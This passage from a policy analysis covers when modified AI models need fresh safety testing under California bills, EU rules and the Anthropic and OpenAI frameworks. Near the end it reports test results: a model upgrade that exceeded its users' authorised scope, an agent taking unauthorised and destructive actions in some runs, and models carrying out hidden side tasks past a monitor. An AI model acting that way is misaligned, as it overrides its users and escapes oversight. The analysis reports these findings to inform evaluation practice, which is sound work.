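This list covered much more than changes to the weights. The bill's definition of a post-training modification included giving a model new tools and removing its safeguards, and the EU's compute test would capture neither. A change counted as fine-tuning only if it used additional data. Simple rounding uses none, so a copy quantized that way would have been a derivative regardless of what it cost to make. A student model trained from scratch on a covered model's outputs isn't a copy of that model, so it would apparently have fallen outside the list, however much it had learned.

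### The gap in the fine-tuning clause

Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies leaves out cheap fine-tuning. If a company spends $50,000 on fine-tuning a covered model, the result is neither an unmodified copy nor a copy whose changes are unrelated to fine-tuning, and it doesn't meet the cost condition. The table shows how the fine-tuning clauses alone would have classified each combination.

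| Operations used for fine-tuning | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10²⁵ | Neither | Derivative |
| Exactly 3 × 10²⁵ | Neither | Fits both definitions |
| Above 3 × 10²⁵ | Neither | New covered model |

At the H100 price and speed used earlier, $10 million pays for about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, so the clause would have covered only training runs between 7 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and almost all fine-tuning uses far fewer.

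The $10 million minimum in the derivative clause was probably a drafting mistake. In June 2024, the clause covered every copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, whatever the cost. In August, the legislature added the $10 million condition to the definition of a new covered model so that smaller companies would not take on a developer's duties. It added the same words to the derivative clause, where they excluded cheap fine-tunes. To leave those with the original developer, the clause needed to cover copies that used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations *or* cost no more than $10 million.

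Published summaries of the clause contradict each other. The law firm Foley described derivatives as copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and mentioned no minimum cost, which matches the June text. The law blog Inside Global Tech gave the condition as at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million, but that threshold defines a new covered model. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* calls any copy or modified version a derivative. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the original developer would remain responsible for fine-tunes costing less than $10 million.

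There are two ways a court might have read the bill to cover cheap fine-tunes. The bill calls a fine-tuned model a "copy", so a cheap fine-tune might have become a derivative as soon as someone combined it with other software, as nearly every product does. The fine-tuned model's training also arguably includes the original run of more than 10²⁶ operations, so it might have counted as a covered model in its own right. The bill's purpose favours including cheap fine-tunes, since they are the easiest way to remove a model's refusals. But a developer facing a penalty would have had a good argument that the clause excluded them.

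### What the original developer would have owed

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived by AGORA, required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model. The protocol had to include tests of whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also had to explain in detail how the tests accounted for later modifications.

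Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to stop the model and its derivatives from causing such harm, and could not release the model or a derivative if the risk remained unreasonable.

The developer had to protect derivatives, report incidents involving them and be able to shut them down only if it controlled them. Its duties to test and to take reasonable care also covered derivatives it did not control, including versions that other people might make from published weights.

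The bill therefore let developers reuse much of the original model's assessment for a derivative. They had to assess the covered model even when they were about to release a derivative, and they didn't need to file a separate statement of compliance for the derivative if they had filed one for the original. But the ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk applied to derivatives too. A developer that released a compressed copy with much weaker refusals couldn't have relied on the original's results if it had reason to think they no longer held. The bill also required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards every year and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor.

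Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a covered model, someone removes its refusals for a few hundred dollars, and someone else uses the result to attack a power grid. If the modified copy counted as a derivative, a court would have asked whether the original developer took reasonable care. A developer that had tried hostile fine-tuning before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would have had a much stronger case than one that had tested only the unmodified model. The penalty could have reached 10 percent of the market cost of the training compute for a first violation, or $10 million if that compute cost $100 million, and 30 percent for later violations.

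The bill would have held the developer responsible for harm only if its own creation, storage, use or release of the model caused or materially enabled that harm. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The developer would probably not have been liable if an attacker could have done the same thing just as easily without the model.

### How the derivative rule changed during 2024

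Legislators changed the definition of a covered model derivative several times as they tried to decide when responsibility should pass to the modifier. Under the March version, the original developer had to place reasonable requirements on people who built derivative models, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Later versions changed when a model stopped being a derivative.

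| Version | When a modified model stopped being a derivative |
|---|---|
| April 16 | Never, unless someone had trained it entirely independently |
| June 5 | When fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original's training compute |
| Committee amendments, June 18 | When fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Final text, August | When fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million |

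Under the April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a company could have trained another company's model for longer than the original developer had, and the result would still have counted as a derivative. The main duties applied only to non-derivative models, so the second company would have avoided most of them. The original developer would have had to plan for dangerous versions that it might enable others to make.

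The 25 percent rule fixed this, and a further amendment made it workable by requiring an original developer that let others fine-tune its model to give them enough information to tell whether they had passed the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, summarised this as publishing the number of FLOP so that others could divide it by four. A similar duty in the EU would reduce the need for its fallback thresholds.

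The 25 percent rule lasted about two weeks. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June 18 hearing, replaced it with the fixed threshold and made original developers responsible for derivatives as well as covered models. This closed a loophole in the earlier text, which exempted derivatives even if the original developer had made them. A developer could have copied its own model onto other hardware and claimed that the copy was exempt.

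The committee also removed a provision that let developers rely on the assessment of another model. Under the "limited duty exemption", a developer could avoid most duties if its planned model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that had already qualified for the exemption, and would have no greater general capability. This resembles the EU Code's lighter treatment of models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Developers had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, when there was nothing to test, and the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22. The blogger thezvi thought the exemption had worked well, because a developer only had to point out that its model was behind others known to be safe.

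The legislature went further than it needed to when it removed the whole exemption. It could have kept the exemption for finished models, whose developers could run the comparison instead of predicting its result.

### Objections about open models

Developers of open models objected that they can't recall, monitor or shut down copies after publishing the weights. The committee quotes the Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, as warning that developers might be liable for uses "over which they have no control" and would be less willing to release models openly. The Chamber wanted liability to fall on the user who intended the harm.

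Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The committee supported it with amendments and answered the complaint about shutdowns by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. It also noted that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have exempted hobbyists and most companies. The section-by-section summary addressed the complaint about liability by explaining that ordinary negligence law already requires people to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, so the bill mainly clarified an existing duty.

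According to thezvi, if any fine-tuning ended the original developer's responsibility, there would effectively be no rules for open models, because anyone can easily undo their safety training. The argument is strong for the removal of refusals, because a developer can foresee and test this before deciding whether to publish the weights.

The objection is stronger for large modifications, and the committee partly conceded it. Under the fixed threshold, the original developer would have been responsible for fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the compute used to train the smallest covered models. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". It compared a leaked and possibly unreliable figure for GPT-4's training data, 13 trillion tokens, with OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples. The committee estimated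 that those examples amount to about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the training data.

But OpenAI had in mind ordinary customisation, not training for dangerous abilities. The committee's remedy was to let regulators change the threshold, starting in 2027, as evidence accumulated. No adjustment could have solved the problem entirely, because a lower threshold would have made original developers responsible for fewer unpredictable changes but also given a developer's duties to more companies whose changes were harmless.

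The standard of care mattered more than the exact threshold. In August, the legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model and its derivatives posed no unreasonable risk with "reasonable care" to avoid such a risk. The final bill would have judged a developer largely on steps it can take, such as trying the attacks that experts would expect and recording the results. That answers much of the objection, although a developer still couldn't have known in advance how much testing a court would consider reasonable.

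### A fixed threshold compared with the EU's

Suppose a company further trains another company's model, which originally took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Under SB 1047, the threshold for a new covered model would have been 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 6 percent of the original compute. The EU's threshold is one third of the original compute, or about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the H100 price above, reaching California's threshold would cost about $42 million and reaching the EU's would cost about $230 million.

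| Further training | SB 1047 | EU compute test |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Original developer stays responsible for the derivative | Modifier isn't a provider |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Modifier becomes the developer of a new covered model | Modifier isn't a provider |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Modifier becomes the developer of a new covered model | Modifier becomes a provider |

The rules for modifications below the threshold matter as much as the threshold's size. SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for harm from these smaller modifications. In the EU, a modifier below the threshold generally has none of a provider's duties, and the original provider has no separate duty to assess the modified model. SB 1047 was stricter on both points, at least for fine-tuning expensive enough to count.

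A fixed threshold is easier to use because a company only needs to know its own compute and whether the original was a covered model, not the original's exact total. But as original models grow, the same threshold becomes a smaller share of their compute. The threshold is 30 percent of the compute for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and 0.6 percent for one trained with 5 × 10²⁷. If a modifier becomes responsible after using far less compute than the original developer did, the rule might discourage useful work on the largest models.

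Larger models reach a fixed threshold with less data, which is why the Commission chose a relative one. For example, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP trains a model with 200 billion active weights on 25 trillion tokens, but one with a trillion active weights on only 5 trillion. Yet the relative threshold lets a modifier do more training without any duties as original models get larger, even though the same amount of dangerous training is no safer when the original took more compute to train.

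SB 1047's cost thresholds would have risen with inflation while the price of computing fell, so a company might eventually have used more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without spending $10 million. In August 2024, thezvi expected this to happen by January 2027. The agency could have raised the compute threshold but couldn't have lowered the cost thresholds. A fine-tune that used more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP but cost less than $10 million would have been neither a new covered model nor, under the fine-tuning clause, a derivative.

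Removing a model's refusals falls far below either threshold. SB 1047 would at least have required someone to consider that modification in advance, if a court read the derivative clause as its drafters probably intended.

### What California requires now

California dropped the idea of derivatives in SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to "frontier models", meaning foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and sets no minimum training cost. The operation count includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later spends another 2 × 10²⁵ fine-tuning it, the model becomes a frontier model.

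A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer, one whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A model card or system card can serve as the report.

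The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a framework that includes its criteria for deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer must follow this framework. It can change the criteria, but it must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Frontier developers below the revenue limit must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to publish a definition.

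The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions an earlier California law with duties that apply again after a "substantial modification" to a generative AI system or service. A court might look to that law for guidance, but it covers ordinary products as well as frontier models, and a change that matters to customers may not affect catastrophic risk.

A new report doesn't always require new tests. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the assessments it made under its framework, and the framework determines how much testing it must repeat. A developer could report that it relied on the original model's biology results if its framework allowed this and it had good reason to think they still held. But it would be hard to defend presenting those results as tests of the new version, because the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic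 risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A developer that sets its own criterion can include changes that use little compute, such as new tools or weaker refusals, and can update the criterion as evidence improves. But it can set the criterion so high that few updates need a report. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. The law doesn't require the department to recommend a definition of "substantially modified", though that would be at least as useful.

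### When someone else modifies a frontier model

SB 53 seems to leave most downstream modifiers without duties. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The natural reading is that the person must have used more than 10²⁶ operations, not inherited them from someone else's model. The law includes the original training run when measuring a modified model, so a modifier might worry that the run also counts towards its own total. But then anyone who fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model on a laptop would be a frontier developer, which is hard to reconcile with the law's stated aim of sparing smaller companies.

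The table applies the better reading to an original trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Modified version | Does SB 53 require a new report? |
|---|---|
| The original developer adds reasoning training | Yes, if the change is substantial under its framework |
| The original developer releases a 4-bit copy | Only if the change is substantial under its framework |
| The original developer trains a separate student with 10²⁴ operations | No, because the student isn't a frontier model |
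| Another company fine-tunes the model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations | No |
| Another company trains the model further with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations | Yes, from that company |

For this original, a downstream modifier would have to use more than 20 percent of its compute to cross the threshold, compared with 6 percent under SB 1047 and a third in the EU. The law applies only when a developer deploys the model to third parties, so these answers assume a public release. For internal use, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, by default every three months.

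A developer that publishes a model's weights should cover dangerous versions that others might make in its own risk assessment before release, although it doesn't have to report on those versions once they exist. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a foreseeable and material risk that deploying the model will contribute to mass death or injury or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Dangerous fine-tuning by others is foreseeable when the weights are public, even though no California law now uses the word "derivative" for the resulting models.

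Cursor's Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, including Moonshot's share, so it falls below the threshold on either reading. The pharmaceutical company's model does too. Even if gpt-oss-120b used all of its roughly 120 billion weights for every token, OpenAI would have had to train it on about 140 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, nine times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

### New York and Illinois

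Other states may treat modified models differently from California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the earlier bill as requiring that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A developer could argue that an attack with a stranger's fine-tuned copy was only a possible consequence of publishing the weights, although the argument would be weaker if the modification was easy to predict.

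The RAISE bill also had a clause on distillation. Such a clause can cover a student that took far less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a developer might need to assess or report on a student in New York that SB 53 leaves out. Whether the clause survived amendment still has to be confirmed in the final statute. The same is true of how Illinois's SB 315, from July 2026, treats modified models. For both laws, a developer should check:

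- whether the compute total includes later training, and whether it includes training by someone else
- whether a modified version needs a new report, and who decides how large the change has to be
- whether the developer has to repeat its tests or only publish what it did
- whether the law covers students trained on a frontier model's outputs

Until a developer has those answers, it shouldn't assume that either state will accept a report written for California or exempt a version that California exempts.

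## When developers' own safety frameworks call for a new assessment

Developers wrote rules for re-testing their own models before any law required them to. A safety framework lists the dangers a company tests for, the capability level it would treat as dangerous and the safeguards it would then need. It also needs a trigger for new assessments, because the company can't repeat every test each time it changes a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first used numerical triggers and now relies on judgment and a regular reporting schedule. OpenAI also relies on judgment.

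SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under that law, but a different document may guide most of its decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and the company uses separate documents to handle legal requirements that differ from it or go further. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI added that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

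### Anthropic's fourfold rule

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. The increase since the last assessment is

E(new) / E(old) = [C(new) / C(old)] × [A(new) / A(old)]

where C is the number of operations and A is how efficiently the training uses them. A developer that doubled its compute and also made its methods twice as efficient would reach the fourfold limit. So would one that used no extra compute but found methods four times as efficient. A threshold in plain FLOP, like the EU's, would miss the second case.

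The developer can't read A directly from a training log and has to estimate it, much as Davidson and colleagues estimated compute-equivalent gains. Their figures for InstructGPT show how much the estimate can depend on the task.

For post-training, Anthropic avoided this problem by requiring a new assessment after six months. If it assessed a model in January and improved the post-training a little every month, a new assessment would be due in July, even if no single update mattered much.

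The time limit was originally three months. Anthropic found that this led its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits that it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. A model tested without these techniques can look less capable than it is, so a better test may well have been worth a longer wait.

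The earlier policy also required a sixfold buffer, meaning that tests had to show a model would stay below the danger level even if its effective compute grew sixfold. A model with that buffer could grow fourfold before its next assessment and still have a 1.5-fold margin. But Anthropic had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, and it concluded that the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. In October 2024, it replaced the figure with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the results.

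### What replaced the numbers

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version tied capability levels to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put them in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others with weaker protections carried on, the world could become less safe.

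That argument is about pausing and has little to do with when to test. The reasons for changing the tests seem to be more practical. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, it also reported that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had therefore already adopted a different kind of trigger, promising a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5.

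Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models used only inside the company if they could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either by sabotaging important work or by automating research. The first report, in February 2026, was about 100 pages long.

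So the company dropped the trigger based on a multiple of effective compute but kept a time-based one. This now applies to all its public models together, which suits a developer that releases new versions every few weeks. It also means nobody has to decide whether a particular update is large enough to include in the report.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi (the blogger cited earlier as thezvi), is more critical. It describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on. The fourfold rule was hard to measure, but an employee could at least have argued that the company had crossed the threshold.

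OpenAI gave a clearer technical reason for changing its approach to testing. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve models with less training than before, and so release them more often. This makes any trigger based on compute less reliable, as the step from DeepSeek's V3 to R1 also shows. OpenAI responded by dividing its tests into automatic "scalable evaluations", which it can run often, and slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and work with outside experts.

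### The clauses in force in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, requires the company to publish a separate analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

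These clauses govern when Anthropic has to publish an analysis. They don't specify which tests to run on each new version, although Anthropic says it runs its evaluations before release.

OpenAI's framework covers any "new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. Its examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it.

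| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | A public model "significantly more capable" than all those already analysed | A "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address |
| Small updates | Wait for the next Risk Report unless they meet the main trigger | Covered if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" |
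| Distilled, fine-tuned or quantized versions | No special rule; Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies this | Ordinarily no additional safety measures if the original was below "High" |
| New features or conditions of use | Anthropic keeps to the safeguards it has described, or reports the changes | Covered if they make an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable" |
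| Regular schedule | Every three to six months | None in the rules on which models to test |
| Who settles unclear cases | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published frameworks. Anyone relying on one should look for the same details, especially which earlier version the company compares a changed model with.

OpenAI's version dates from April 2025 and is overdue for replacement. OpenAI said then that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the level above "High". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity on September 1, 2026, but in late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026)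 still described the threshold from the April 2025 text. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no posts between October 7 and November 9.

### Changes the clauses could miss

Both companies' main triggers are based on capability, so like the EU Code's benchmark condition, they can miss changes that weaken a model's refusals. A compressed copy that refused fewer harmful requests wouldn't be "significantly more capable" than the original, so Anthropic wouldn't have to analyse it separately. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards in line with what its last Risk Report describes, or to track and report noteworthy changes, but it usually reports them in the next Risk Report, which may be up to six months away.

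Ignoring refusals is easier to justify in OpenAI's rule for distilled, fine-tuned and quantized versions, because the rule applies only when OpenAI has already found that the original falls below "High". Whether a model refuses to help with a biological weapon matters less if it couldn't give much help anyway. The rule therefore fits the evidence on compression fairly well, as long as the original tests used a version that didn't refuse. The rule doesn't apply to versions of models above "High", for which safeguards matter most.

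The exception to that rule is when there is "reason to believe" that capability has increased significantly. If OpenAI itself had trained gpt-oss-120b on the pharmaceutical company's lab reports, the data would arguably have given it such a reason, at least in biology. In practice, OpenAI appears to treat specialised models cautiously. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a model for life-sciences research and lists eight tests under biological and chemical risk, including troubleshooting in virology and predicting how coronaviruses enter cells. The addendum also has separate sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

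The word "unexpectedly" means that, again, a developer may have to test an update to learn whether it needs testing. The automatic evaluations would catch many such cases if OpenAI ran them on every update, but the framework requires them only for models it already covers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, approves of the clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. For this reason, it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

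### Inheriting a conclusion from a stronger model

Anthropic made this comparison for two models it released in September and October 2026. On its Transparency Hub, which summarises the tests of each Claude model, Anthropic (2026) says that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached the company's higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less capable on most tests, so Anthropic applied the same conclusion to it. Sonnet scored 167.93 on the company's index of overall capability, and Opus scored 169.12.

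Anthropic doesn't describe Sonnet 5.5 as a modified version of Opus 5.5, so the two may share no weights. But the reasoning resembles the EU Code's comparison with a reference model, and it requires a separate comparison for each kind of risk, which an overall index can't provide.

Anthropic estimated that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, was less able to help develop new biological weapons than Opus 5 and much less able than Mythos 5.1. But Haiku did better than both on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. It struggled with longer research tasks and with using those predictions to design new sequences, so Anthropic kept its conclusion. That seems reasonable, but Anthropic could only consider the exception because it had run the test.

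Because Haiku was not among the most capable models, Anthropic also reduced its testing for chemical and biological risk, using only automated tests and leaving out those with human experts and participants. Four of the automated tests were for the lower threshold, which covers help for people with basic training in making known weapons. Anthropic treated Haiku as having reached that threshold and gave it safeguards to match, so a mistake in the automated tests would matter most at the higher threshold.

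Anthropic tested each model's behaviour separately instead of carrying results over from one model to another. It measured whether each model could complete a harmful side task without an automatic monitor catching it. On one test, when the monitor couldn't see the model's reasoning, Haiku succeeded 6 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 49 percent, partly because Haiku often declined to try. Sonnet 5.5 succeeded less often than Opus 5.5 but more often than the older Sonnet 5. Anthropic notes that a less capable model can still pose this kind of risk, which is a good reason to test each one.

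### The same weights with more computation

OpenAI has reused results most directly for its "pro" models, which have the same weights as an ordinary model but use more computation on each answer. When it released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to o3's system card instead of publishing a new one, because the underlying model was the same. According to the GPT-5 system card, the pro version works on several attempts at once ("parallel test time compute"). OpenAI called the ordinary version's results "strong proxies" and did not rerun its safety evaluations on the pro version.

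OpenAI made an exception for biology. The ordinary model was near the "High" threshold there, and the company acknowledged that extra computation could raise scores on some evaluations, so it tested the pro version as well.

A simple calculation shows how much several attempts can help. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, the attempts are independent, and it can always recognise a correct answer. With n attempts, it succeeds with probability

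1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 10 percent chance of success on one attempt, eight attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 57 percent. Extra attempts don't help if the initial chance is zero. The actual gain is usually smaller than this calculation suggests because models can't always pick out their best answer.

The average score on a test isn't enough to predict the gain from repeated attempts. If a model scores 50 percent because it always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, eight attempts leave it at 50 percent. If another model scores 50 percent because it has an even chance on every problem, eight attempts could take it to 99.6 percent. A developer that wants to reuse results for a pro version should therefore check how often the ordinary model solves each problem over repeated attempts.

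The case for reusing the ordinary model's assessment is that an attacker can do much the same thing without a pro model, by asking the ordinary one many times and having another model choose the best answer. Tests of the ordinary model should already allow for this. OpenAI's framework calls for tests that use the most capable settings and the best software available for getting results out of a model. If the testers did that, a pro version adds little they haven't seen. But outsiders can't copy OpenAI's method exactly without access to the model's full reasoning, so a pro version could still do better than anything an attacker could build. OpenAI also regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

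Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, objected that the company hadn't published a system card for o3-pro. He pointed out that companies publish system cards, not just model cards, because more than the model matters. If OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would hardly differ, he thought it should have said so. Another critic wanted to see o3-pro's own scores next to o3's. People later made similar complaints about the pro version of GPT-5.4 because they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had checked it privately.

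OpenAI's decision on GPT-5 was better than its decision on o3-pro because the company stated which results it was reusing and why, and ran new tests in the field where a small gain could have changed the conclusion. However, the argument for reusing results applies only to capabilities. A model that takes several steps or chooses among its own answers could behave differently, even if it scores low for deception on single answers.

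### An upgrade that OpenAI held back

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped plans to release an upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests, the upgrade had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised.

A rule based only on capability thresholds might not have caught this. GPT-6 Astra was already at "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level, so no gain in hacking ability could have moved its successor into a higher one. The problem was the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra describes strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, whether they come from misuse or from the model itself. Protections against the model's own actions are less certain when it exceeds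 its instructions.

OpenAI's framework does allow for such a case, though less directly. A report on safeguards can include the argument that the model consistently follows instructions and that those instructions rule out severe harm. If an upgrade follows instructions less reliably, that argument no longer holds and the old report no longer addresses the risk. This works only if OpenAI tests the behaviour of every upgrade, regardless of how it expects capability to change.

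OpenAI seems to reassess many of its updated models. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an October update to those two models, lists tests of refusals, attempts to bypass safeguards, hallucinations, compliance with restrictions, and deception. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, 2026, describes controls applied in stages. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them when staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them.

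OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that it did release, also met the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and it kept the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra. It published the tests in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rather than in a separate system card. Some of the tests checked whether Terra respected warnings and whether it declined to exploit a planted weakness when a hacking problem was hard.

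*OpenAI 公示 GPT-6.1 Terra 安全测试*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, gives some of the results. In 48,690 simulated tasks, OpenAI's review process flagged Terra 22 times for behaviour at severity level 3 or above, 42 percent fewer times than GPT-6 Sol. But Terra did worse than GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in several less severe categories, including getting around restrictions, leaking data and destructive actions.

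In a coding test with several AI agents, Terra took unauthorised actions in 11 of 80 runs (13.75 percent). The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 1.25 percent, which would be one run in 80. This gap is unlikely to be chance, although OpenAI cautions that simulated tests may not match real use. Terra could reasonably inherit Astra's protections, but nobody could have inferred Terra's behaviour from Astra's results or from those of another model with the same version number.

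### A number, a judgment or both

A fixed multiple of effective compute gives a company less room to justify skipping a test, but effective compute is difficult to estimate and doesn't measure changes in behaviour. The "significantly more capable" standard avoids the calculation and its false precision, but Anthropic doesn't define it, and the people who apply it are under pressure to release the model. A calendar limit is a useful compromise because everyone can see when it has passed.

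But calendar limits are too slow to be the only trigger. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary from September 2026, claims that OpenAI could do most of the training for version 6.1 within a week. If that is right, 26 such rounds of training would fit into six months. A company that works at this speed needs automatic tests on every version, plus a calendar limit on the time between full assessments.

Developers also need a fixed point of comparison for small updates, as under the EU's Code of Practice. Four updates that each multiply effective compute by 1.5 would together exceed Anthropic's old fourfold limit (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), but none would exceed it if the developer compared each version only with the one before.

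Anthropic's current clause could allow a mild form of this problem. Anthropic compares a new model with all models whose risks it has publicly analysed, and an analysis in a system card counts. If every release has a brief analysis, each new model will have a recent predecessor for comparison, and none might be "significantly" better. The Risk Reports limit this problem because Anthropic has to review all its public models again within six months. It would be safer to compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment, separately for each danger.

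The size of the safety margin should also matter. OpenAI set a good example when it retested GPT-5 pro only in biology, where the ordinary model was close to the threshold.

At both companies, insiders make the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being just as risky. The trust can ask for an external review. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model. It then recommends safeguards, which senior management can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

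Under these arrangements, a completed assessment gets more scrutiny than a decision not to do one. Outsiders can criticise a published Risk Report, but they may have nothing to read if staff decide that an update is too small to require a new assessment. OpenAI documents the group's decisions, and employees can ask for a summary, but it promises to publish results only for major deployments. A developer could fix this with little effort by publishing a short note with every update that relies on earlier results. The note would name the version tested, the results relied on and the person who approved the decision.

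## Checking that the version tested is the version released

A developer needs to know which version of a model produced earlier test results before relying on them. This can be hard because developers usually keep training a model while the tests run. Suppose a team begins a month of biology tests on the June 1 version, post-training continues until June 20, and the company releases the model on July 1. The biology results then come from a version with 19 fewer days of training than the one customers use.

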